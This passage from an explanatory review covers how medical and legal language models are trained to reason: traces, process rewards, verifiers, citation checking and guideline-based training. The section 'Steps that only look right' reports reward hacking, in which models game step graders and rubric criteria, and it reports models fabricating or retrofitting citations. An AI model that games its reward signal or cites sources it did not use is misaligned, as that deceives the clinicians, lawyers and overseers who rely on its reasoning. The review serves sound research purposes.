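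For half of these questions, GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought and an answer. A verifier, also GPT-4o, compared the answer with the correct one. If they did not match, the software randomly chose one of four instructions: explore a new approach, go back to an earlier step, check the current reasoning, or correct it. GPT-4o continued until the verifier accepted its answer, and Chen and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-4o kept getting wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each successful search as a flowing monologue with words such as "hmm" and "wait". When the trained model writes "wait", it may therefore be copying this style without having found a mistake.

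Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, on these traces. They then used the other half of the questions for reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which is based on the final answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1, and one without reasoning 0. The model's average on medical tests rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after fine-tuning and to 63.9% after reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter version improved less, from 70.3% to 73.4%.

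They also varied the training material. On MedQA, a set of American licensing exam questions, the model scored 58.7% before training. It scored 60.0% after training on the letters of the correct options, 65.2% after training on written answers without the reasoning, and 69.0% after training on the full traces. Training on written answers without the reasoning therefore produced more than half of the improvement seen with full traces.

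The verifier was right in about 95% of the 200 decisions that Chen and colleagues reviewed by hand, but it checked only the final answer, so it could accept a trace with a false step if the conclusion was correct. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of HuatuoGPT-o1's traces, in which GPT-4o describes early steroids as not strongly effective against acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The paper says this contradicts established findings.

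Wu, Deng and colleagues used a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the links between them, to keep the reasoning steps closer to medical facts. GPT-4o picked out the concepts in each question and its correct answer, and software found the shortest paths between them. One path linked difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination), and ataxia to medulloblastoma (a brain tumour). GPT-4o selected the most relevant paths and wrote an explanation from them. The researchers then had a model answer each question using only the explanation, and kept the 32,682 explanations, out of about 45,000, that led it to the correct answer.

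Training on MedReason's traces raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 45.8% to 51.2%, compared with 49.9% for HuatuoGPT-o1's. Doctors in seven specialties compared pairs of explanations without knowing their source, and preferred MedReason's in every specialty. This is some evidence that the steps improved as well as the answers. But the method works backwards from a known diagnosis. A doctor who meets a patient with ataxia does not know that the path should end at a brain tumour, and the path contains no reason to prefer a tumour to the other causes. GPT-4o has to supply that part of the differential diagnosis from memory.

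Wu, Deng and colleagues also made MedReason-8B by training HuatuoGPT-o1 further on their traces. In their tests, MedReason-8B scored 57.3% and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 55.9%. Ren and colleagues later retested both models on a partly different set of exam-style tests, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored higher. They also built a harder test from 1,000 hospital admissions, in which a model has to identify a missing medicine or choose the right procedures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

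| Model | Training | Exam-style tests | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 51.5 | 28.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Medical, from Llama | 57.8 | 37.3 |
| MedReason-8B | Medical, from HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 55.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 54.6 | 40.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Medical, from Qwen2.5 | 58.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 66.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 | General | not tested | 64.1 |

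On the hospital records, HuatuoGPT-o1's training added almost nine points to Llama's score but less than one to Qwen2.5's. Qwen3-8B, with no extra medical training, had the highest average on both sets of tests among the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The medical traces seem to give weaker models some abilities that newer general models already have. Ren and colleagues also suggest that traces based on exams and synthetic questions prepare a model poorly for real patient records.

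### A stronger legal model

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent legal model of this kind in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They took questions and answers from Chinese court documents and used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to write the reasoning that leads from each question to its answer. After filtering, they had 2.73 million examples, over a thousand times as many as Chu and colleagues had, plus about 36,000 for case law. They trained Qwen3-8B on these examples.

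Hu and colleagues also changed how the model learns from a trace. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the model's errors over all the tokens in an example. If the trace has 900 tokens and the answer has 100, the trace makes up 90% of the average and the model learns relatively little from the answer. Hu and colleagues instead average the two parts separately and then combine them with a chosen weight. With equal weights, each token in this answer counts nine times as much as a token in the trace. This helps the model reach the right conclusion, but errors in the reasoning count for less.

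The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a main reward for its final answer and extra rewards based on checks such as whether a cited statute exists and agrees with the conclusion. The software applies the extra rewards one at a time. When one stops improving the model's score on a separate set of questions, the software drops it and restores the model to its best earlier state.

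On a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese court cases, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 64.1 to 76.7 out of 100 after fine-tuning, then to 77.9 after reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 74.7, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 68.0. Two older specialist legal models scored 37.3 and 44.8. The trained model also beat DeepSeek-R1 (70.8), which wrote the reasoning traces used to train it. It could do so because the correct answers came from the courts, not from DeepSeek-R1.

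Most of the improvement was in finding the right law. The score for applying statutory provisions rose from 31.5 to 68.9, compared with 64.4 for Gemini. The score for justifying the judgment rose from 65.2 to 75.1, about the same as a far larger general Qwen3 model, which scored 74.8. Gemini remained better at predicting fines. The training examples came from the same kind of court documents as the test cases, so the results give little indication of how the model would handle an unfamiliar legal system or a client's disorganised file.

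*PoliLegalLM* (2026) reports a smaller lead for another Chinese legal model. This 30-billion-parameter model scored 60.95 on LawBench, a collection of Chinese legal tasks, while a general Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 59.74. On a second legal benchmark, the legal model came close to the best general models but did not beat them.

### Specialised models against general ones

Specialised medical training usually improves a model but seldom makes it better than the strongest general models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Medical training improved nearly all of the base models' results, but general models led overall. On tasks with checkable answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general model, came first, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth.

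Baichuan-M3 did better on open-ended tasks, where it came third behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. It also clearly outperformed a general Qwen3 model of the same size on these tasks, although the Qwen3 model had scored slightly higher on the checkable ones. The order at the top is less certain because two model graders, one of them from OpenAI, marked most of the open-ended answers. Baichuan's earlier medical model, M2, has 32 billion parameters but outperformed some much larger general models, which shows that specialisation can partly make up for size. Ren and colleagues report that M2's training included medical texts with added reasoning traces, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

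Other comparisons from 2026 had mostly similar results. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), commercial general models such as GPT-5.2 did best, followed by open general models and then specialised medical models. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), which uses long patient histories, also found no consistent advantage for medical models over the best general ones. The benefit of medical training also depends on model size. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 models with their medical versions. Medical training helped the 4-billion-parameter model in most specialties, but gave the 27-billion-parameter model no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

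Specialised training can also do harm. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, was worse at interpreting medical jargon than its general counterpart and more overconfident about it. The training seems to have made the model rely too heavily on parts of the network that respond to jargon, without reorganising its knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's score on English medical exam questions rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning on a single diagnostic task, but its score on Chinese ones fell by 2.6.

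There are exceptions, mostly in narrower areas. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models averaged 64.1% on final diagnoses in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.0% for commercial models. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 5,000 items and found that medical models did better on tasks centred on diagnosis, while general models did better on decision support and dialogue. They suggest sending each question to whichever kind of model suits it.

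Specialisation may be most useful where general models have had little suitable text to learn from. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained small models further on German medical text. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against a 24-billion-parameter general model as before. A model of that size can also run on a hospital's own computers, which helps keep patient records private.

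The training also has to match the task. *LAMUS* (2026) found that general-purpose legal training did little to help models label the parts of an argument in American court decisions. Legal models did worse at this than Llama 3 8B, a general model, while fine-tuning on the labelling task brought large gains. Hu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their model learned from court documents and then answered questions about court cases. But the general models it beat all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so it may no longer be ahead.

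## Rewarding and checking single steps

An outcome reward, like the one in HuatuoGPT-o1's training, can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A process reward scores each step, so it depends on a grader that can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### A correct diagnosis with a false step

Suppose a model writes four steps about the woman who became breathless after her hip operation, and the scan then shows a clot in her lung.

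| Step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She had surgery ten days ago, which makes clots more likely. | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Her swollen calf could be a clot in the leg, and part of it may have travelled to the lung. | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Her chest X-ray is clear, which confirms a clot in the lung. | 1 | 0 |
| 4. The most likely diagnosis is a clot in the lung. | 1 | 1 |

Step 3 is false because a clear X-ray doesn't confirm a clot. People with asthma often have clear X-rays too. The outcome reward is a single 1 for the whole answer, so training makes all four steps more likely. A model that learns step 3 may diagnose a clot in a breathless patient with asthma.

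*FAPO* (2025), which trains models on mathematics, reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct answers. Rewarding those answers speeds up early learning but later reinforces the unreliable reasoning. *CARE* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where models learn shortcuts in the data that lead to the right label.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured how rewards affect citations in a medical model that searches for evidence and cites it. After fine-tuning, 16.5% of the claims in its evidence summaries had no citation or cited a passage that did not support them. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of unsupported claims rose to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was answering from memory and adding citations afterwards. They then trained a version that got credit for a correct answer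 only if its citations supported every claim. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the sources.

### How FaithMed rewards steps

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, reward a medical model for its steps as well as its answer. At each step the model writes some reasoning, then either searches a medical library or gives its answer. A second language model grades the step on up to five stages of evidence-based medicine:

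- Ask: does the model turn the case into a precise clinical question?
- Acquire: does it search for information that the decision depends on?
- Appraise: does it report the retrieved passages accurately and point out conflicts and gaps?
- Apply: does it check that the evidence fits this patient and use it to exclude alternatives?
- Assess: does it acknowledge uncertainty and trade-offs, and reconsider a tempting wrong answer?

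Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to write 26 yes-or-no criteria. They tested these on 300 reasoning traces, merged criteria that gave similar results, removed those that nearly every trace met or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. This left 15 criteria, which a medical expert then edited. The grader uses only the criteria relevant to each step. For example, it grades the opening step on asking and a search on acquiring.

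During training, the model makes eight attempts at each question, and the software compares steps taken from similar states. All the opening steps form one group, because the model has seen only the question. Later steps belong together if the previous search returned similar text. The reward for a step is:

r = Σ (J − μ)

J is 1 if the step meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and μ is the average score on that criterion in the group. The sum covers every criterion that applies. If a step meets one criterion that half the group meets and fails another that a quarter meets, its reward is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. (The paper's appendix also describes r as an average of these differences.)

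The software then calculates an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the step:

A_step = (r − mean of r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group + ε)

A_answer = (R − mean of R over the eight attempts) / (standard deviation of R)

A = A_answer + λ × A_step

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so the answer has far more influence than the step. If four of the eight attempts are correct, A_answer is about 1 for every step in those four. A poor step with an A_step of −2 would still have a total of 0.9, so training would make it more likely, by only slightly less than it would a good step.

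The criteria might also miss the false claim about the X-ray. One criterion checks whether cited claims match their passages, but none directly checks whether an uncited medical claim is true.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models for 300 rounds of 32 questions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the grader. The library contained medical research, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical tests, three of which supplied no training questions.

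| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the model can search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Outcome reward and one process score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Outcome reward and step rewards | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring the process helped much more when each step had its own reward. With one score per attempt, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the model later reads the results. However, more than half of the larger model's gain over the outcome reward came from one test of medical calculations. That model's accuracy also fell from 66.1% to 63.5% on one of the three new tests. Step rewards added less (1.1 and 2.1 points) when the models had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

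The larger model's score for acquiring evidence rose from 30% to 54%, for applying it from 23% to 41%, and for assessing the decision from 9% to 19%. These scores appear to come from the same Gemini model that did the grading during training. A newer Gemini model gave nearly the same averages, although about a fifth of its individual judgements differed.

One of the paper's examples of good reasoning concerns a 12-year-old with leprosy and four numb patches of skin. The trained model found a passage that recommends two drugs for patients with few patches, and it rejected the option that included a third, clofazimine. But the passage reflects older guidance. Since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both forms of leprosy, so a reasoning step can follow its source accurately and still be out of date.

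### Testing graders on wrong medical steps

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well graders find errors in medical reasoning. Language models inserted errors into correct chains of reasoning, and 86 doctors reviewed the results. The test contains 113,910 labelled steps across 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted chain.

The errors are of 14 types: redundant steps, circular reasoning, false medical facts, invented findings, contradictions, overconfident claims, events in the wrong order, neglect of the patient's circumstances, skipped safety checks, missing prerequisites, distracting details, dismissed alternatives, wrong numbers and differential diagnoses that are too narrow. In one corrupted chain, the fifth step contains an invented result for a tumour blood test. Later steps rely on this result, but the chain still ends with the correct diagnosis.

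The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the grader's flags that are correct and R is the share of relevant steps that it found. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 out of 100, the highest among models that received only a prompt. A Qwen3-8B grader trained on 6,870 similar questions scored 86.6. It found 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones in the corrupted chains. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, found more of the wrong steps (85.7%) but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones, so it would be almost useless as a source of rewards.

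The trained grader found 97.5% of the wrong numbers but only 53.4% of the missing prerequisites, 67.2% of the false medical facts and 68.8% of the missing safety checks. A model rewarded by this grader could skip a safety check without penalty nearly a third of the time. The grader also learned from errors made in the same way as the test errors, so it may do worse on errors that models make on their own.

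Zheng and colleagues also used the step scores to choose among 64 answers to the same question. Weighting each answer's vote by its score raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over a simple majority vote. Picking the answer with the best score did worse than the majority vote in five of six comparisons.

### A verifier that searches for evidence

A grader that works from memory may share the mistakes of the model it grades. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Med-TIV, a verifier that can search medical abstracts and textbooks. It reads the question and the reasoning, searches for evidence on a doubtful claim, and searches again if necessary. It then writes a critique and scores the whole chain of reasoning 1 if it is free of errors and 0 if not. The critique can discuss individual steps,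 but Med-TIV does not score them separately.

Med-TIV itself learns from an outcome reward, which it earns when its verdict matches the label and its output has the right format, whatever the quality of the critique. The same problem can therefore arise in training Med-TIV, because a correct verdict can reinforce a bad critique. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this training gives no direct guidance on when to search or how to use the evidence.

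On MedQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.0% of the questions correctly with one attempt and 66.4% with a majority vote among several attempts. Counting only the answers that Med-TIV accepted raised accuracy to 75.3%. An earlier medical reward model, Med-PRM, reached 70.0%. Med-TIV helped the stronger Qwen2.5-32B much less, raising its majority-vote accuracy from 75.3% to 76.0%.

Most of the gain came from training the verifier to judge reasoning, and search added little. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 69.6%, and one trained with search raised it to 70.5%.

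### Rewards for legal reasoning

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to sort the defects of Chinese legal answers into three groups:

- Style: imprecise terms, subjective language, or sentences unlike those in real judgments.
- Element: missing or wrong parties, facts, statutes or decisions.
- Chain: steps that are out of order, missing, incorrect or redundant.

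Software scores style by comparing the answer with real judgments. A language model scores the elements, and it also scores the chain when the task has no fixed sequence of steps. It must locate each defect in the chain. Its instructions give examples of defects, including a missing causal link between a breach and a loss, and a step that treats fraud as established when the source only suggests it. These defects lower the score of the whole answer, so LexReward, unlike FaithMed, does not credit each step separately.

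Several answers often get the same score, which gives a model little to learn from. Cai and colleagues therefore paired better answers with worse ones and trained a separate reward model for each group of defects. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)))

Here s₁ is the reward model's score for the better answer and s₂ is its score for the worse one. The loss is about 0.13 when s₁ is 2 higher than s₂, and about 2.13 when it is 2 lower.

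They then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B separately for each group. For comparison, they also trained it with simpler rewards. The reward for the style group was word overlap with a reference text, and the reward for the other two groups was a correct final answer.

| Training | Style, out of 10 | Element, out of 100 | Chain, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
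| Fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Fine-tuning, then simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then LexReward | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

LexReward added six points to the element score, which measures answers such as the charge, the statute and the length of the sentence, but only 0.4 points to the chain score. Within the chain test, the score for the final judgment rose from 26.5 before any training to 38.5, but the score for identifying the statutes behind it fell from 42.1 to 39.6.

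The instructions for scoring elements may encourage false precision. They assign a very low score to a phrase such as "according to relevant law" and the highest score to a citation with the law's name, article number and content. The grader is told to penalise unsupported content but has no reference answer, so it could give a high score to a precise citation of the wrong article.

### Steps that only look right

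The main objection to process rewards is that a model learns to write whatever the grader approves. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics using step scores alone. The models earned rewards above 0.9 out of 1 with accuracy below 4%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports empty or nonsensical answers that also scored highly. Wrongly approved steps are especially harmful in training because they can reinforce false reasoning, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out.

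Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in medicine, though with rewards for whole answers rather than single steps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. In the rejected cases, the answer had typically met only part of a criterion, or GPT-4o-mini had inferred something that the answer never stated.

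With a stronger grader, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%. The criteria were also a problem. Strong models that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while those that compared the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised a small model's score on the usual kind of criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that prompt, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

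The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. Suppose an answer omits an urgent referral but meets three minor criteria. If all four criteria have equal weight, the answer gets three points out of four. If they form a group that counts only when all four are met, it gets none. A method based on such groups raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

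FaithMed's step criteria could be open to the same kind of gaming. One criterion requires the model to name a tempting wrong answer and then reject it. A model that goes straight to the right answer fails, so training could teach it to pretend to consider a wrong one first. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models may satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims. But they also kept the outcome reward, and accuracy rose, unlike in the mathematical experiments that used step scores alone.

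The best evidence against the objection comes from MedAgent-R1, where the reward depends on whether a cited passage supports a claim. Unsupported claims fell, as measured by GPT-5.5, which played no part in the training. The overlap between the model's evidence summaries and lists of claims prepared by doctors also rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100. Checking a claim against a passage seems to allow fewer empty steps than checking whether the reasoning contains the expected features.

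## Tying steps to guidelines, statutes and formal rules

Developers can tie a reasoning step to something outside the model in three main ways. Software can retrieve a guideline or statute for the model to cite, developers can train the model on rules taken from guidelines, or the model can translate the problem into formal logic for another program to solve. Each method gives people something to check the step against, but the source, the rule or the translation can be wrong.

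### Four ways a citation can fail

In the dispute over the bakery's oven, a model's citation could fail in any of these ways:

| Failure | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A Court of Appeal judgment that no court ever gave | Look up the citation |
| The source exists but does not say it | Section 5 of the Limitation Act 1980, cited for a rule that time runs from discovery of the fault | Read the source |
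| The source is no longer in force | The Limitation Act 1939, which also set a six-year limit but which the 1980 Act replaced | Check for later changes |
| The source is accurate but does not bear on the step | Section 8 of the 1980 Act, which gives twelve years for contracts made by deed | Compare the source with the facts |

Invented sources are the only errors that software can easily catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in a public database and flags those it cannot find. The tool does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. American lawyers check whether a decision is still good law by using a citator, a service that records when later courts overturn or weaken a decision, but the established ones require a paid subscription. Seeing that section 8 is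 irrelevant also requires knowing that the oven contract was not made by deed.

Correcting a legal brief's false quotations can leave its descriptions of cases inaccurate. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained of invented quotations in the plaintiffs' brief, and the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising it with an AI tool without verifying the citations. The lawyer's corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

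Even an accurate and relevant citation does not show that the source influenced the answer, since the model may have added it afterwards, as MedAgent-R1 seems to have done.

### How often citations fail

Early studies found high error rates. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, and Magesh and colleagues, in a study first released the same year, found that legal research tools did so on 17% to 33%. These figures cover more than invented cases, because a hallucination here means false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact.

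Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive versions of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so the current rate may be different.

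Language models invent fewer references when they can search, but they still invent some. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

Legal tools that retrieve real statutes can also retrieve the wrong ones. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in American states. Westlaw's AI survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64%, while a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered, for example, that Alaska may deduct overpaid food benefits from unemployment payments, and it cited unrelated sections.

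These scores may be too low. The answer key came from government lawyers who had missed some provisions. When Afane and colleagues corrected the key for their own research tool, that tool's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%, but they did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they supplied.

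*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reference as fabricated if a bibliographic search could not find its title. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined half of the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Across all 26 models, fewer than half of the references the search found were correct in every field, such as journal and year.

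An accurate reference can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to compare medical claims with the articles cited for them. When GPT-5 cited articles by DOI, a code that publishers assign to each article, most of the codes were invalid. When a citation led to a real article, the article failed to support the claim in 47.5% of cases. The rate was similar when GPT-5 cited articles by ordinary bibliographic details. GPT-5 also made 18.6 to 36.3 claims per answer, compared with 10.3 for human experts, which gives a doctor more to check.

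Figures on how often models rely on sources no longer in force are harder to find. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. FaithMed's outdated advice on leprosy drugs is a medical example of the same failure.

Models can help check citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. A lawyer using it would still have to read many cases the brief had cited correctly.

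### Invented authorities in court

In June 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten invented cases in that dispute and tracks court decisions worldwide that deal with such material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

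Charlotin's total of 2,334 includes cases with only false quotations or misdescribed decisions, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database also cannot include filings whose errors nobody noticed, so the total is not an exact count of filings with invented authorities.

Charlotin logged fewer new cases as 2026 went on, with 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues had found steady growth, but their paper appeared in June, before most of the decline. The decline may also partly reflect which errors courts notice, since a judge can quickly check whether a case exists but has to read it to see whether a brief misdescribes it.

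The database also includes cases involving specialised legal products. In April 2026, a federal court in California fined a lawyer $2,500 over three invented cases, and the entry lists Lexis+ Protégé as the tool. Another entry from that month lists CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters. Error rates for these tools can't be calculated from the database because it doesn't record how often lawyers use them without incident.

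Decision-makers have also relied on authorities that do not exist. In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award on this ground. The arbitrator had given reasons, but the parties could not find the sources cited in them.

### LEGO: finding statutes that work together

Most retrieval software looks for passages that resemble the question. This can fail in law because the statutory article that determines the answer may share few words with the facts. *LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese exam question that mentions transport repeatedly. A search for similar text can lead a model to the option that names the transport company. But it matters more that B, the person in the question, has no contract with that company, because a contract generally binds only its parties.

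LEGO therefore searches a graph of legal norms. Over seven months, legal experts wrote 409 cards about the Chinese Civil Code, each stating a rule with its conditions, effects and exceptions. The graph links the cards' concepts to 1,211 of the Code's 1,260 articles. For each question, the software finds the eight most relevant rules and then selects articles one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest score:

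score = d + λ₁g + λ₂n − λ₃o

Here d is the article's similarity to the question, and g is the strength of its link to the relevant rules. The variable n counts the relevant rules that the article would newly cover, and o counts those that earlier selections already cover. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each part.

Suppose the software has already chosen an article on carriers' liability, λ₂ and λ₃ are both 0.1, and two remaining articles have the same g, so we can leave g out of their scores. Another article on carriers has a similarity of 0.70 but repeats one rule, so it scores 0.60. The article on who is bound by a contract has a similarity of 0.55 but adds a rule, so it scores 0.65 and the software selects it.

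The language model then receives the text of the articles but not the graph. It writes an analysis in three parts: the provisions and how they relate, the relevant facts, and a conclusion on each answer option. The prompt includes eleven more instructions, for example to distinguish whether a contract is valid from whether ownership has passed.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 723 civil law questions from China's national judicial exam. Some questions have several correct options, and an answer counted as correct only if it named all the correct options and no others. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent.

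| Articles supplied | Ordinary chain of thought | IRAC | Provision, fact, conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 31.1 | – |
| Ordinary retrieval | 34.3 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| LEGO's graph | 35.6 | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Articles cited in the official explanation | 34.7 | 37.9 | 41.2 |

The graph and the template worked best together. With LEGO, the small model did about as well as GPT-5 (37.5%) and DeepSeek-V3 (40.0%), two far larger models answering without retrieval. LEGO's advantage looks larger on the 62 questions that need four or more provisions, where it scored 38.7% and the next best systems scored 32.3%, but that is a difference of only four answers.

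In the last row of the table, the model was given the articles from the official explanation and still got almost 59% of the questions wrong. Better search could therefore add very little to LEGO's score, and most of the remaining errors must come from how the model uses the law. Chen and colleagues found that the model often treated unmet conditions as met.

The graph also improves the search only modestly. LEGO's first eight articles included 72.5% of the articles cited in the official explanations, compared with 68.4% for a plain search of the Code by meaning. Without a reasoning template, accuracy was nearly the same with the two searches (30.3% and 29.6%).

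On a separate test of practical case analyses, LEGO scored 47.4 for reasoning, compared with 46.5 for ordinary retrieval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether the written analyses are correct as explanations or reflect how the model reached its answers. But the cited articles give a lawyer a short list of texts to check.

### MedGuideX: turning guidelines into training data

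Clinical guidelines often contain rules of the form "if the patient has these findings, do this". In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned such rules into code and used the code to write training questions. GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from 841 American guideline documents and arranged them as decision trees. Software converted the trees into 2,793 short programs, each of which takes a patient's findings and returns the recommended action.

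One guideline covers how to collect urine from a child with a suspected kidney infection. A simplified version of its rule is to use a clean-catch sample if a reliable one is possible, and a catheter if not. The code can produce two kinds of question:

- Factual: a reliable clean catch is not possible for this child. How should the doctor collect the sample?
- Counterfactual: the doctor used a clean catch. What should the doctor have done if a reliable one had not been possible?

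Running the code gives the answer to each question, and GPT-5.4 writes the reasoning from the path the program followed. The full version of the counterfactual questions leaves out one fact. The model has to infer that fact from the original recommendation, change the stated finding and apply the rule again.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on about 10,000 of these questions. They then used reinforcement learning on the factual ones, rewarding answers that matched the program's. The 9-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical tests rose from 53.3% to 58.9%, while GPT-5 scored 65.3%. Giving the original model retrieved guideline passages added only 0.8 points, and fine-tuning it on the raw text of the guidelines lowered its score by 4.8 points.

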